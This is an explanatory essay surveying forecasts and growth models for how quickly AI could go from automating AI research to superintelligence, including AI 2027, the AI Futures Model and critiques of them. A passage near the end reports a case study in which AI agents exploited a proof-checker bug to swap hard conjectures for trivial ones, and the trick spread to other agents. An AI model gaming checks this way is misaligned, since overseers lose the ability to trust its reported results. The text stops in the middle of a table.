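All the durations so far measure how long efficiency takes to rise by some factor. Superintelligence requires abilities that no earlier system had, and a company could become very efficient at running AI without getting closer to them. Ho and Whitfill remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Ord says that models of rising efficiency describe an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet produced a model of intelligence itself.

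These calculations use two kinds of efficiency. Inference efficiency is about how much computing power it takes to run a system. If it doubles, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips, so *L* = *C* · *A* follows directly. Training efficiency is about how much computing power it takes to make a system with given abilities. If that doubles, the company can train a better system on the same chips, but it doesn't automatically get more workers.

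Existing estimates of *r* for AI use training efficiency. To use them in the model, Chan and colleagues have to assume that a system trained with twice the effective compute does the work of twice as many researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could understate the benefit of further training, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, or overstate it, if further training improves research quality only slightly.

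Ord thinks the efficiency model gives something of a lower bound on how explosive progress could be, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mixture of the two. That is a reason to expect more progress than the model predicts, but it doesn't show how much progress is needed to reach ASI.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the two kinds of improvement. It models AI research as many tasks, only some of which AI can do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of effort on one holds back the whole project. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development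 of OpenAI's first GPT models, as the simpler model implies.

If AI can do half of the tasks, the human researchers concentrate on the other half. With Tadepalli's value for how easily one task substitutes for another, research output can then rise to at most about 6 times what the humans would produce alone, even with unlimited computing power. The maximum is about 62 times if AI can do 80% of the tasks, and about 2,200 times if it can do 95%. Greater efficiency brings output closer to the maximum but can't raise the maximum itself.

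Greater capability also has a limited effect if efficiency stays fixed. If a company's chips can do the work of 500 researchers, total research output can't exceed that of the human staff plus 500 more researchers, however many tasks the AI learns. Sustained acceleration therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the pace. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen without full automation, provided the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking quickly.

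Tadepalli estimates separate returns for the two:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Returns on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The threshold is again 1 for each. The capability estimate relies on METR's finding that task length doubles every four to seven months. Tadepalli converts that trend into a share of research tasks by assuming a particular distribution of how long the tasks take people. If research contains many tasks unlike the ones METR tests, the true returns on capability could be much lower.

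In simulations that vary all the inputs, 49% of runs produce an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of runs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Measuring it better would resolve more of the uncertainty than measuring everything else in the model better combined.

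Tadepalli counts any run in which the growth rate eventually keeps rising, so the 49% isn't the probability of a quick step to ASI. An *r* of 1.07 is enough to count, but in the worked example, with λ at 1, it gives *s* = 0.07 and a little over seven years for a 100,000-fold gain. The model also leaves out the need for computing power in experiments and training, which could slow progress in the runs that do explode.

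### Before full automation

The simple model starts when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop can sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They trace the effects of a 1% improvement in algorithms, which changes how hard the next discovery is and also makes AI more capable, speeding up research. If the two effects together raise the rate of discovery by more than 1%, progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

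Suppose the first effect alone raises the rate of discovery by only 0.2%, because new ideas have become harder to find. Progress fades if better AI adds 0.5%, for a total of 0.7%, but accelerates if it adds 0.9%, for a total of 1.1%. In the fully automated model, the size of the first effect is 1 − β and the contribution from better AI is λ.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate how much AI research productivity must rise for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find that each extra point must raise productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report. Over ten points, gains of 9% would multiply productivity by about 2.4, compared with about 4 for gains of 15%.

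They conclude that AI progress isn't accelerating by itself yet, but the figure has been rising. Both numbers are uncertain, and the lower one depends on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. The index may also rise because AI gets better at research benchmarks without getting better at other work. In that case, the feedback loop could speed up while general ability improved more slowly, and ASI could arrive later than the index suggests.

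### How far software can improve

No version of the loop can run forever. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. If software could improve at most 10,000-fold, it could not cover the 100,000-fold distance in the worked example on its own, whatever the value of *s*. Reaching ASI would then also require more or better chips.

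Davidson and Houlden (2025) include such a ceiling in their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which they run many times with different inputs. To set the ceiling, they interviewed people about how AI could become more efficient than the human brain and how large the gains might be, then asked others to review the answers. They call the resulting estimates especially speculative.

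One of the authors accepted, in reply to readers, that the ceiling is far more uncertain than the simulations allowed for, and that a wider range would give a higher probability to very dramatic explosions. A higher ceiling lets an explosion go further, but it doesn't necessarily bring ASI much sooner. In the worked example with *s* at 0.5, efficiency passes the 100,000-fold mark after 1.8 years whether the ceiling is ten times or a million times higher than that, unless progress starts to slow well before the limit.

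## How do forecasts built on successive milestones reach their durations?

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project divide the path from AGI to superintelligence into steps, each ending at a milestone, whereas a growth equation gives one smooth curve from full automation onwards. They estimate how long each step would take, then run many simulations to see how the uncertainties combine. The results depend mainly on how much they expect AI to speed up research at each milestone, and nobody has been able to measure that speedup for the later milestones.

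### AI 2027: human years divided by a speed-up

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set out the calculation behind the AI 2027 scenario. They assume that a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027. An SC does the coding for AI research as well as a company's best programmer and 30 times faster. The company can run 30 copies for every human researcher on 5% of its computing power. The next milestone is SAR, which in this version must also work 30 times faster than the best human researcher. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the company's median researcher. The last is ASI, which has a similar lead at every cognitive task.

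For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help or additional chips. They then estimate how many times faster research would go with the AI available at each milestone, and divide the human time by that speed-up.

| Milestone | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Research speed-up | Median date (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
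| SC | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| SAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| SIAR | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| ASI | – | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The median time from SC to ASI is about a year. The scenario itself runs slightly faster and reaches ASI in December 2027.

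Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four cases to estimate how long people would take to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They give a 15% chance that the first SC is already a SAR, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hardest to automate. They give a 25% chance that developers only need to build new training environments that use no more computing power than the old ones, which would take people about two years. They also give a 30% chance that the new environments need much more computing power, and a 30% chance that closing the gap requires new science. Either of those would take people about five years. Combining the cases gives a 15% chance of no wait and otherwise a median of four years.

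The speed-up is 5 at the start of this step and 25 at the end. If it rises by the same proportion with each year of human work completed, the four years pass as follows:

| Year of human work | Speed-up | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 to 7.5 | 2.0 months |
| Second | 7.5 to 11 | 1.3 months |
| Third | 11 to 17 | 0.9 months |
| Fourth | 17 to 25 | 0.6 months |

The total is 4.8 months, the same as a constant tenfold speed-up would give. Including the 15% chance of no wait lowers the median to about four months, close to the 0.3 years from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation.

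By the same arithmetic, the 19 years of research from SAR to SIAR shrink to three and a half months, and the 95 years from SIAR to ASI shrink to two months. In total, research that would take people 118 years takes about ten months. The published median is a few months longer because the last step could finish at most two months sooner than this estimate but could take decades longer.

Almost all of the reduction from 118 years of human-only work comes from growth in the speed-up. If the speed-up stayed at 5, the work would take more than 23 years. If it rose to 25 and stopped there, the work would take about five years. A reader who accepts every human-only time in the forecast could therefore reasonably expect a takeoff several times as long as the one forecast.

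Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder (SC) would make coding about 100 times faster but AI research as a whole only 5 times faster, because people would still choose the experiments and wait for them to run. They estimate that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would make research 25 times faster. To reach that figure, they combined three methods, relying most on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. The respondents knew how research works today, but none had worked with a SAR.

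Kokotajlo and Lifland also report a slower combined forecast from four people at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Its median for the step from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's own forecast. Its upper estimate was 2.1 years, compared with just under one in theirs.

The human-only times for the later steps are even harder to check. The interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million, which effectively means that nobody knows how difficult it is. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They argue that there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively, so any forecast of takeoff has to use judgement somewhere. That is a fair defence of making the forecast, but it also means that the one-year median mainly reflects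 what two well-informed people believed in early 2025.

### Davidson's 20% to 100%

Tom Davidson had used milestones in his 2023 Full Takeoff Model. As the AI Futures Project describes it, the model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and covers the period from when AI can do 20% of them to when it can do all of them. Davidson measured the distance between these two milestones in effective compute. He estimated how much AGI would require by comparison with the human brain, then estimated how much less would be enough to automate 20% of the tasks.

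In the model, each newly automated task adds to the research effort, which makes software more efficient. Greater efficiency raises effective compute, which automates more tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective compute must grow by three orders of magnitude to go from 20% to 100% automation, and that it grows by one order of magnitude a year. Without feedback, this takes three years. If automation doubles the pace from the halfway point, it takes two years and three months.

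Davidson's interval, from 20% to 100%, ends roughly where most estimates of the step from AGI to superintelligence begin. If that interval is short, there is reason to expect the next step to be short too, because the same feedback would continue and be stronger. But people who quote Davidson's interval as "takeoff" alongside AI 2027's are comparing the approach to AGI with what follows it.

With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating these inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE, a similar model, predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings.

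Faster growth in chips and algorithms would also shorten the interval. In the invented example without feedback, growth that is 50% faster cuts the interval from three years to two. Faster growth doesn't test the estimate of the distance, though, because that came from a comparison with the brain.

### Coding, taste and self-improvement

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 calculation with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI research from the present until AI abilities approach their ultimate limits. It keeps Davidson's feedback from partial automation but estimates what automating coding requires by extrapolating benchmark results instead of comparing AI with the brain.

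The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's coders. The AI Futures Project starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. It guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, then simulates when AI will reach it. The simulation allows for slower growth in chips and staff, AI's help with the research, and the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

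In the second stage, which ends with a SAR, AI acquires the research taste that an AC may lack. Research taste is skill in choosing and interpreting experiments. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. How long the stage takes depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how quickly that taste improves, and how short the company is of computing power for experiments.

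In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Better coding matters less and less because computing power limits how many experiments the company can run. Better taste becomes the main way to speed up progress. The simulations with the fastest takeoffs usually include what the AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste is enough to make each doubling of AI capabilities take less time than the last, without more chips or better coding.

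In the model, whether this happens depends on a comparison like the one between λ and β in the growth equation, but with the quality of the researchers' choices in place of their number. Each doubling needs more research effort than the last, but AI's taste also improves during it, so each experiment contributes more. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose every doubling needs 1.5 times as much effort as the previous one. If better taste makes experiments 1.8 times as valuable with each doubling, the next doubling takes 1.5/1.8, or 83%, as long. If the first doubling takes four months, an endless series of them would take two years in total. If taste makes experiments only 1.3 times as valuable, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows until the company gets more chips.

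Each person can run the model with different settings. Lifland published the results for his, along with the probabilities he believes after allowing for what the model leaves out:

| Time from AC to ASI | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Over 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

The model's median is therefore more than three years, much longer than the one year in the AI 2027 forecast. Part of the difference comes from the starting point, since an AC is slightly weaker than an SC. Lifland's own median is below three years only because of his adjustments.

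He expects a faster takeoff mainly because the model omits the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. Factories change more slowly than software, but he thinks a year might be enough for a substantial effect. This automation would help most in the simulations where taste alone can't sustain the acceleration, so he raises his probabilities most in the one-to-three-year range. He also expects companies with vast amounts of automated labour to move into kinds of research that need less computing power.

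Lifland thinks that when a model contains undiscovered mistakes, the real process usually turns out slower than forecast, so he moved his forecast for the arrival of AC later. He thinks the same point applies to takeoff, but that the arguments for speed outweigh it. Someone who gave it more weight would stay closer to the model's 43% probability of a takeoff under three years.

Kokotajlo is more doubtful about the model itself. He calls it the best available model of AI research automation, but he doesn't trust it very much on dates, and relies on it because he knows of no single method he trusts more. He trusts it even less on takeoff speeds because the subject is so poorly understood and has received so little attention.

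### One parameter and twenty-one years

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa criticizes the first stage of the AI Futures Model. He points out that the model has 33 parameters and that changing one of them can move the arrival of AC from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before.

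Small differences in such a parameter add up over successive doublings. If the first doubling takes four months and the rest take equally long, ten doublings take 40 months. They take 26 months if each is 10% shorter than the last, and 64 if each is 10% longer. Kwa doubts that anyone can settle the value, because the time horizon is too poorly defined. He would rather measure how much AI speeds up real work.

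Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and took him about 15 hours to build. He left out research taste and assumed that AI never quite automates all of the work. People do whatever AI can't, so when a fraction *f* of tasks is automated, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much human effort. That is twice as much at 50% automation and 100 times as much at 99%.

Research speeds up by far less than a hundredfold, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa's equation raises the hundredfold gain to a power between about 0.1 and 0.35, so automating 99% of the tasks makes research between 1.6 and 5 times as fast if the supply of chips stays the same. The AI 2027 forecast assumes research becomes 25 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and 2,000 times as fast with artificial superintelligence (ASI).

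The two forecasts are still compatible, because a SAR also chooses better experiments. Kwa presents his model as a forecast of when AI research will be automated, not of how long superintelligence takes afterwards. He writes that takeoff could be faster than his model implies if superhuman taste in choosing experiments makes research orders of magnitude more efficient. The large speed-ups behind the shortest durations therefore depend heavily on taste, and a reader who doubts that AI can choose experiments far better than the best people has little reason to accept them.

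The AI Futures Model treats labour and computing power as slight complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. When Kwa asked why, Lifland said that Kwa's simpler formula would let unlimited computing power produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers, which he considered implausible. Kwa finds this less implausible, and adds that the choice hardly matters over the period in question because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only by a factor of 10 to 100.

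Kwa's forecast leaves out the disputed parameter, but its median date for 99% automation is still in 2032. His criticism casts more doubt on the AI Futures Project model's dates for AC than on its durations after AC, which depend more on the taste parameters, though those are no better measured. The project acknowledges that only some of the model's inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses, which readers can replace with their own on its website.

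### What the 2026 revisions changed

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues revised their forecasts in April, August and November 2026, mostly by changing dates. A forecast can move several years closer without any change in the expected length of takeoff, and the April revision came close to doing that.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newly tested models had continued a fast trend in METR's time horizons, and both shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Their medians for TED-AI, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones' median dates hardly changed. Kokotajlo made minor changes to his takeoff settings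 that gave slightly faster results.

Another method adjusts the duration for the observed pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the scenario's quantitative predictions and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, about a year and a half instead of one year. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to 75%, which would make the takeoff 16 months long. Both durations assume that the 2025 shortfall in benchmark scores, revenue and chips would continue in the same proportion once AI was doing the research, and the AI 2027 forecast gives no reason to expect that. Before allowing for help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected the pace to fall further as growth in computing power and staff slowed.

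The 16 August revision responded to the weakness Kwa had criticised. Lifland and colleagues conceded that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an AC, and that disagreements about the shape of the trend lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other ways to estimate when an AC will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

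The simplest version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in the spring of 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence because he had chosen his inputs before calculating the results. But the same people guessed the inputs for every method and already had an opinion about the answer, which the AI Futures Project acknowledges as a source of bias.

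The August revision also changed the expected duration. Earlier versions of the model let a company benefit from a better algorithm as soon as it was discovered. The new version first simulates the training run needed to produce an AI that uses the algorithm, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. A forthcoming test of research taste led Lifland to make two changes that speed takeoff up. He raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves, and he now estimates that a top researcher's taste is worth 4 times a median researcher's, up from 3.7.

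The project had overlooked retraining time until 2026, and Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, suspected that the model was still missing similar delays. He therefore gave every simulation a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum for the takeoff from AC to TED-AI. To allow for automated hardware research, he also gave each one a maximum, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. A quarter of his simulations therefore can't take longer than two years, and half can't take longer than five, whatever the rest of the model implies. Halstead is open about these adjustments, but his low probability of a long takeoff comes partly from the maximums he assumed.

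Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead clarified in August that all their forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government-imposed delay between AC and ASI would lengthen the actual interval without making the forecast wrong.

### "In 2027 After All"

The sharpest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues published "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" on the project's site. They all now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Lifland's median for SAR had been about 2030, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

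The main cause was a METR report on how much AI had accelerated progress at Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from publication, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the estimate into new dates:

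| Method | Result for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending engineers' own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first three methods end at SAR, so they don't estimate how long superintelligence takes to follow. Lifland and colleagues also cite a toy model by Davidson that reaches superintelligence about a year from now, not from SAR, but only if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. For the period after SAR, they otherwise rely on the AI Futures Model, with the same parameter ranges as before.

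Lifland and colleagues filtered the model's simulations, keeping only the runs that reached the observed speed-up by November. Before the METR report, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. The remaining runs are a good guide to what comes next if the model was right and events followed one of its unlikely paths. But if the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, those runs may have matched the speed-up for reasons that don't apply in reality. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model but came to no strong conclusion. They also found that the forecast becomes slower when the runs must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

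Even so, the new probabilities imply that they consider a quick step from SAR to TED-AI quite likely. If SAR hadn't arrived by 10 November 2026 and TED-AI follows it before 2028, the interval between them is less than 14 months. Someone who gives that outcome a 65% chance must therefore give at least 65% to an interval that short, and someone at the low end of the group's range must give at least 35%. These figures aren't comparable with Lifland's 30% for a takeoff of under a year, because he measured takeoff from AC to ASI. The November update gives strong reasons for an earlier start to takeoff, but much less new evidence about its length.

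Mowshowitz thinks the change in dates goes a little too far and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He doesn't dispute the duration. He expects a company with a SAR to use it to build better AI and quickly reach TED-AI or ASI.

### From AI research to everything else

Karthik Tadepalli, whose model separated capability from efficiency, disputes that step in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli argues that the METR report is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI will automate its own development. They doubt that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly produce an AI that surpasses experts in every other field, because doing so might require data from outside AI research that is slow to collect.

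The objection applies to every version of the forecast. AI 2027 uses speed-ups in AI software progress to shorten the path to an AI that is superhuman at everything. The AI Futures Model likewise calculates general ability from ability at research. If medicine or management requires experience that research taste can't replace, AI could become superhuman at developing AI in 2027 and still need years to pass the TED-AI test.

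The AI Futures Project has partly conceded this by calling its translation from research skill to general ability very rough. One argument for the short estimate is that a system better than any human at AI research would also be good at finding ways to learn other skills from less data, since AI researchers work on data efficiency. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck from hard-to-measure tasks plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side. Neither side estimates how long the missing data would take to collect, so collecting it could add anything from weeks to many years to the forecasts.

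## What could stretch the step to decades?

Slow data collection is one of several obstacles that could lengthen the step from AGI to superintelligence. A company might also run short of computing power for experiments, still need people for some of the work, or have to wait for new systems to train and new chip factories to be built. But an obstacle that only cancelled the speed-up from automated research would probably not make the step last decades, because AI also improves without that speed-up.

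The table shows how long the step would take with no such speed-up. It uses the yearly growth factors that Genewein and colleagues estimate, and Aschenbrenner's guess that superintelligence needs 100,000 times as much effective compute as AGI.

| What keeps improving or growing | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a 100,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, hardware and investment | About 10-fold | 5 years |
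| Algorithms and hardware | 4.5-fold | 7.7 years |
| Hardware and investment | 3.75-fold | 8.7 years |
| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 10.5 years |
| Hardware only | 1.5-fold | 28 years |

Someone who expects the step to take decades therefore has to believe that much of today's growth will stop, that the distance is far greater than Aschenbrenner guesses, or that superintelligence needs something that effective compute doesn't measure.

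### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which requires chips. If a company adds many automated researchers but no chips, the researchers will have far more ideas than they can test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, the research organisation where Tom Davidson works, calls this one of the strongest objections to a software-driven intelligence explosion.

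The objection depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company minimizing its costs will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress.

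Suppose σ is 0.5 and labour and computing power have equal weight. If both start at 1, research effort is also 1. Ten times as much labour raises it to 1.82, and a thousand times as much to 1.998. It can never pass 2 unless the company gets more computing power.

Whitfill and Wu work out what this means for the growth model, in which λ measures the benefit of more researchers and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find:

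| Elasticity | What a software-driven explosion requires |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ greater than β |
| σ equal to 1 | λ times labour's share of research effort greater than β |
| σ below 1 | β below zero, so that ideas get *easier* to find |

They find the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

To estimate σ, they collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so they could check how far the companies shifted towards it. Their basic model gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, a tenfold fall in the relative price of computing power would lead a company to use about 380 times as much of it per employee. Labour could then replace chips quite easily, and an explosion would be possible.

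Their other model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, so each experiment needs more computing power as those runs grow. The estimated elasticity in this model is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. More efficient software wouldn't help either, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion.

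The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it keeps the number of large experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted. Still, if the basic model were correct, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

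Small experiments are one way around the problem. If researchers can predict how a method will work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute of one full-scale test. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. If the number of automated researchers grew a hundredfold and each still needed as many tests, the tests would have to shrink to a hundred-thousandth of full size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and that automated researchers might learn to do it better. They also accept that researchers may learn little from small tests about what works in ever larger systems.

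Even if labour and computing power are complements, the limit on research speed could be well above today's pace. The ceiling in the example was 2 because it started with equal amounts of labour and computing power. If computing power were ten times as plentiful as labour at the start, unlimited labour would speed research up elevenfold. Ho and Whitfill found that OpenAI's spending on computing power was growing faster than its staff, which suggests that labour may have been getting scarcer relative to computing power.

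Whitfill and Wu don't convert their results into years, but the growth formula allows a rough conversion. If the supply of chips stays fixed and automated researchers add nothing, research effort stays constant while ideas get harder to find. In that case, if efficiency initially grows threefold a year and β is 0.2, a 100,000-fold gain takes 41 years. If automation doubles the initial pace, it takes about 20. A shortage of computing power could therefore add decades, but only if companies also stop adding chips. If they keep buying chips and use them for more experiments as well as larger training runs, progress could continue at roughly today's pace, and the shortage would add years rather than decades.

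### Work that only people can do

A small amount of human work can limit how fast an otherwise automated project goes. Suppose that 5% of AI research stays at human speed and AI does the rest instantly. A project that took 100 days would then take five, so research would be 20 times as fast, and faster AI couldn't raise that figure. If AI did its share 100 times as fast as people rather than instantly, the whole project would be about 17 times as fast.

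This calculation assumes that nothing can replace the human part. Tadepalli's model allows some substitution between tasks, which makes the ceiling much higher:

| Share of tasks left to people | Maximum speed-up without substitution | Tadepalli's maximum | Time for ten years of research without substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | About 6 | 5 years |
| 20% | 5 | About 62 | 2 years |
| 5% | 20 | About 2,200 | 6 months |

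Neither column accounts for a shortage of chips. Even without substitution, leaving 5% of the work to people adds only about six months for each decade of ordinary progress, while leaving half adds years. The need for human work can cancel the gain from automation, but it can't make research slower than it is now, so on its own it doesn't explain an estimate of several decades.

The human-only share also shrinks as AI improves. Tadepalli describes this with an elasticity, the percentage by which the share falls when the technology improves by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the share, so the ceiling without substitution rises from 20 to 40 and then to 80. Human work would remain a serious limit only if some tasks stayed hard to automate for a long time or companies reserved some for people, for example by requiring a person to approve each new training run.

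Chan and colleagues report that Davidson and three co-authors modelled hardware and software research and found that an explosion is possible even when difficult tasks slow the rest, if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues call this evidence indirect because nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow the others.

### Data and feedback from the real world

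Language models learn from text that people have written, and the supply is limited. Chan and colleagues write that after 2028, internet data is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

Companies partly avoid this problem by having models produce their own training data. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the company trains the next version on the attempts that worked. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero searched ahead to find better moves than its neural network first suggested, then trained the network on those moves. Training a model on its own output without such selection can make the model worse.

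Forethought replies more generally that software progress means getting the same abilities from less computing power and less data, so a forecast that extrapolates it doesn't assume that the amount of data will keep growing. An AI company could also invent a learning method that needs fewer examples while working entirely inside a data centre, and then apply it to ordinary jobs. This answers the claim that an explosion needs ever more data, but training sets were growing rapidly while researchers made the progress that forecasters extrapolate, and some of the methods behind that progress may work less well without that growth.

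Cunningham and colleagues assume that data improves a system's abilities but doesn't help discover algorithms. A company could therefore keep finding better algorithms while its systems improved slowly at anything for which it had little data. Mathematics and programming suit trial and error because a computer can check the answers. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be similar, since an AI agent can test a change and see whether it helped, unlike biology, where feedback may be slow, noisy and expensive.

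The delay from slow feedback depends on whether experiments have to run in sequence. A laboratory with enough money and equipment can finish a thousand independent one-year experiments in a year. But ten one-year experiments will take ten years if the result of each is needed to design the next, however intelligent the designer is. A superintelligence would presumably need fewer experiments, but nobody can say how many fewer.

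The "abstraction barrier", which Genewein and colleagues attribute to their co-author Alexander Lerchner, is a stronger version of this concern. Today's systems learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words. If they can't form new ones from raw observations, they might recombine human knowledge at great speed without going far beyond it. Genewein and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a modern model trained only on the science known before Newton would reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. People needed centuries of observation and experiment to develop those concepts. If AI had to do the same, its intelligence might grow only as fast as empirical science.

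Genewein and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and offer a partial counterargument. Even if each copy stayed near human level, a huge number of fast copies working together might still count as ASI by their definition. Numbers alone would probably not meet the AI Futures Project's definition, so the barrier would delay ASI more by that definition.

Companies also need to measure progress to make it. Once AI is better than the people who mark its work, they may not notice when it scores well without doing the task. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread to other agents, although some reported the cheating and organised a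 boycott. An automated research programme could waste a lot of time on false improvements like these.

Problems with data might delay the automation of AI research by only months, because that research produces much of its own feedback. The same problems could delay ASI by decades if it has to be superhuman in nearly every field, including those where evidence comes slowly.

### Four generations a year

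Chan and colleagues note that training a leading AI system can take three months or more. If each system has to finish training before it can help to build the next, a company gets at most four generations a year, however clever each one is. The time to superintelligence then depends on how much each generation improves:

| Gain in effective compute per generation | Generations needed for a 100,000-fold gain | Time at three months each |
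|---|---|---|
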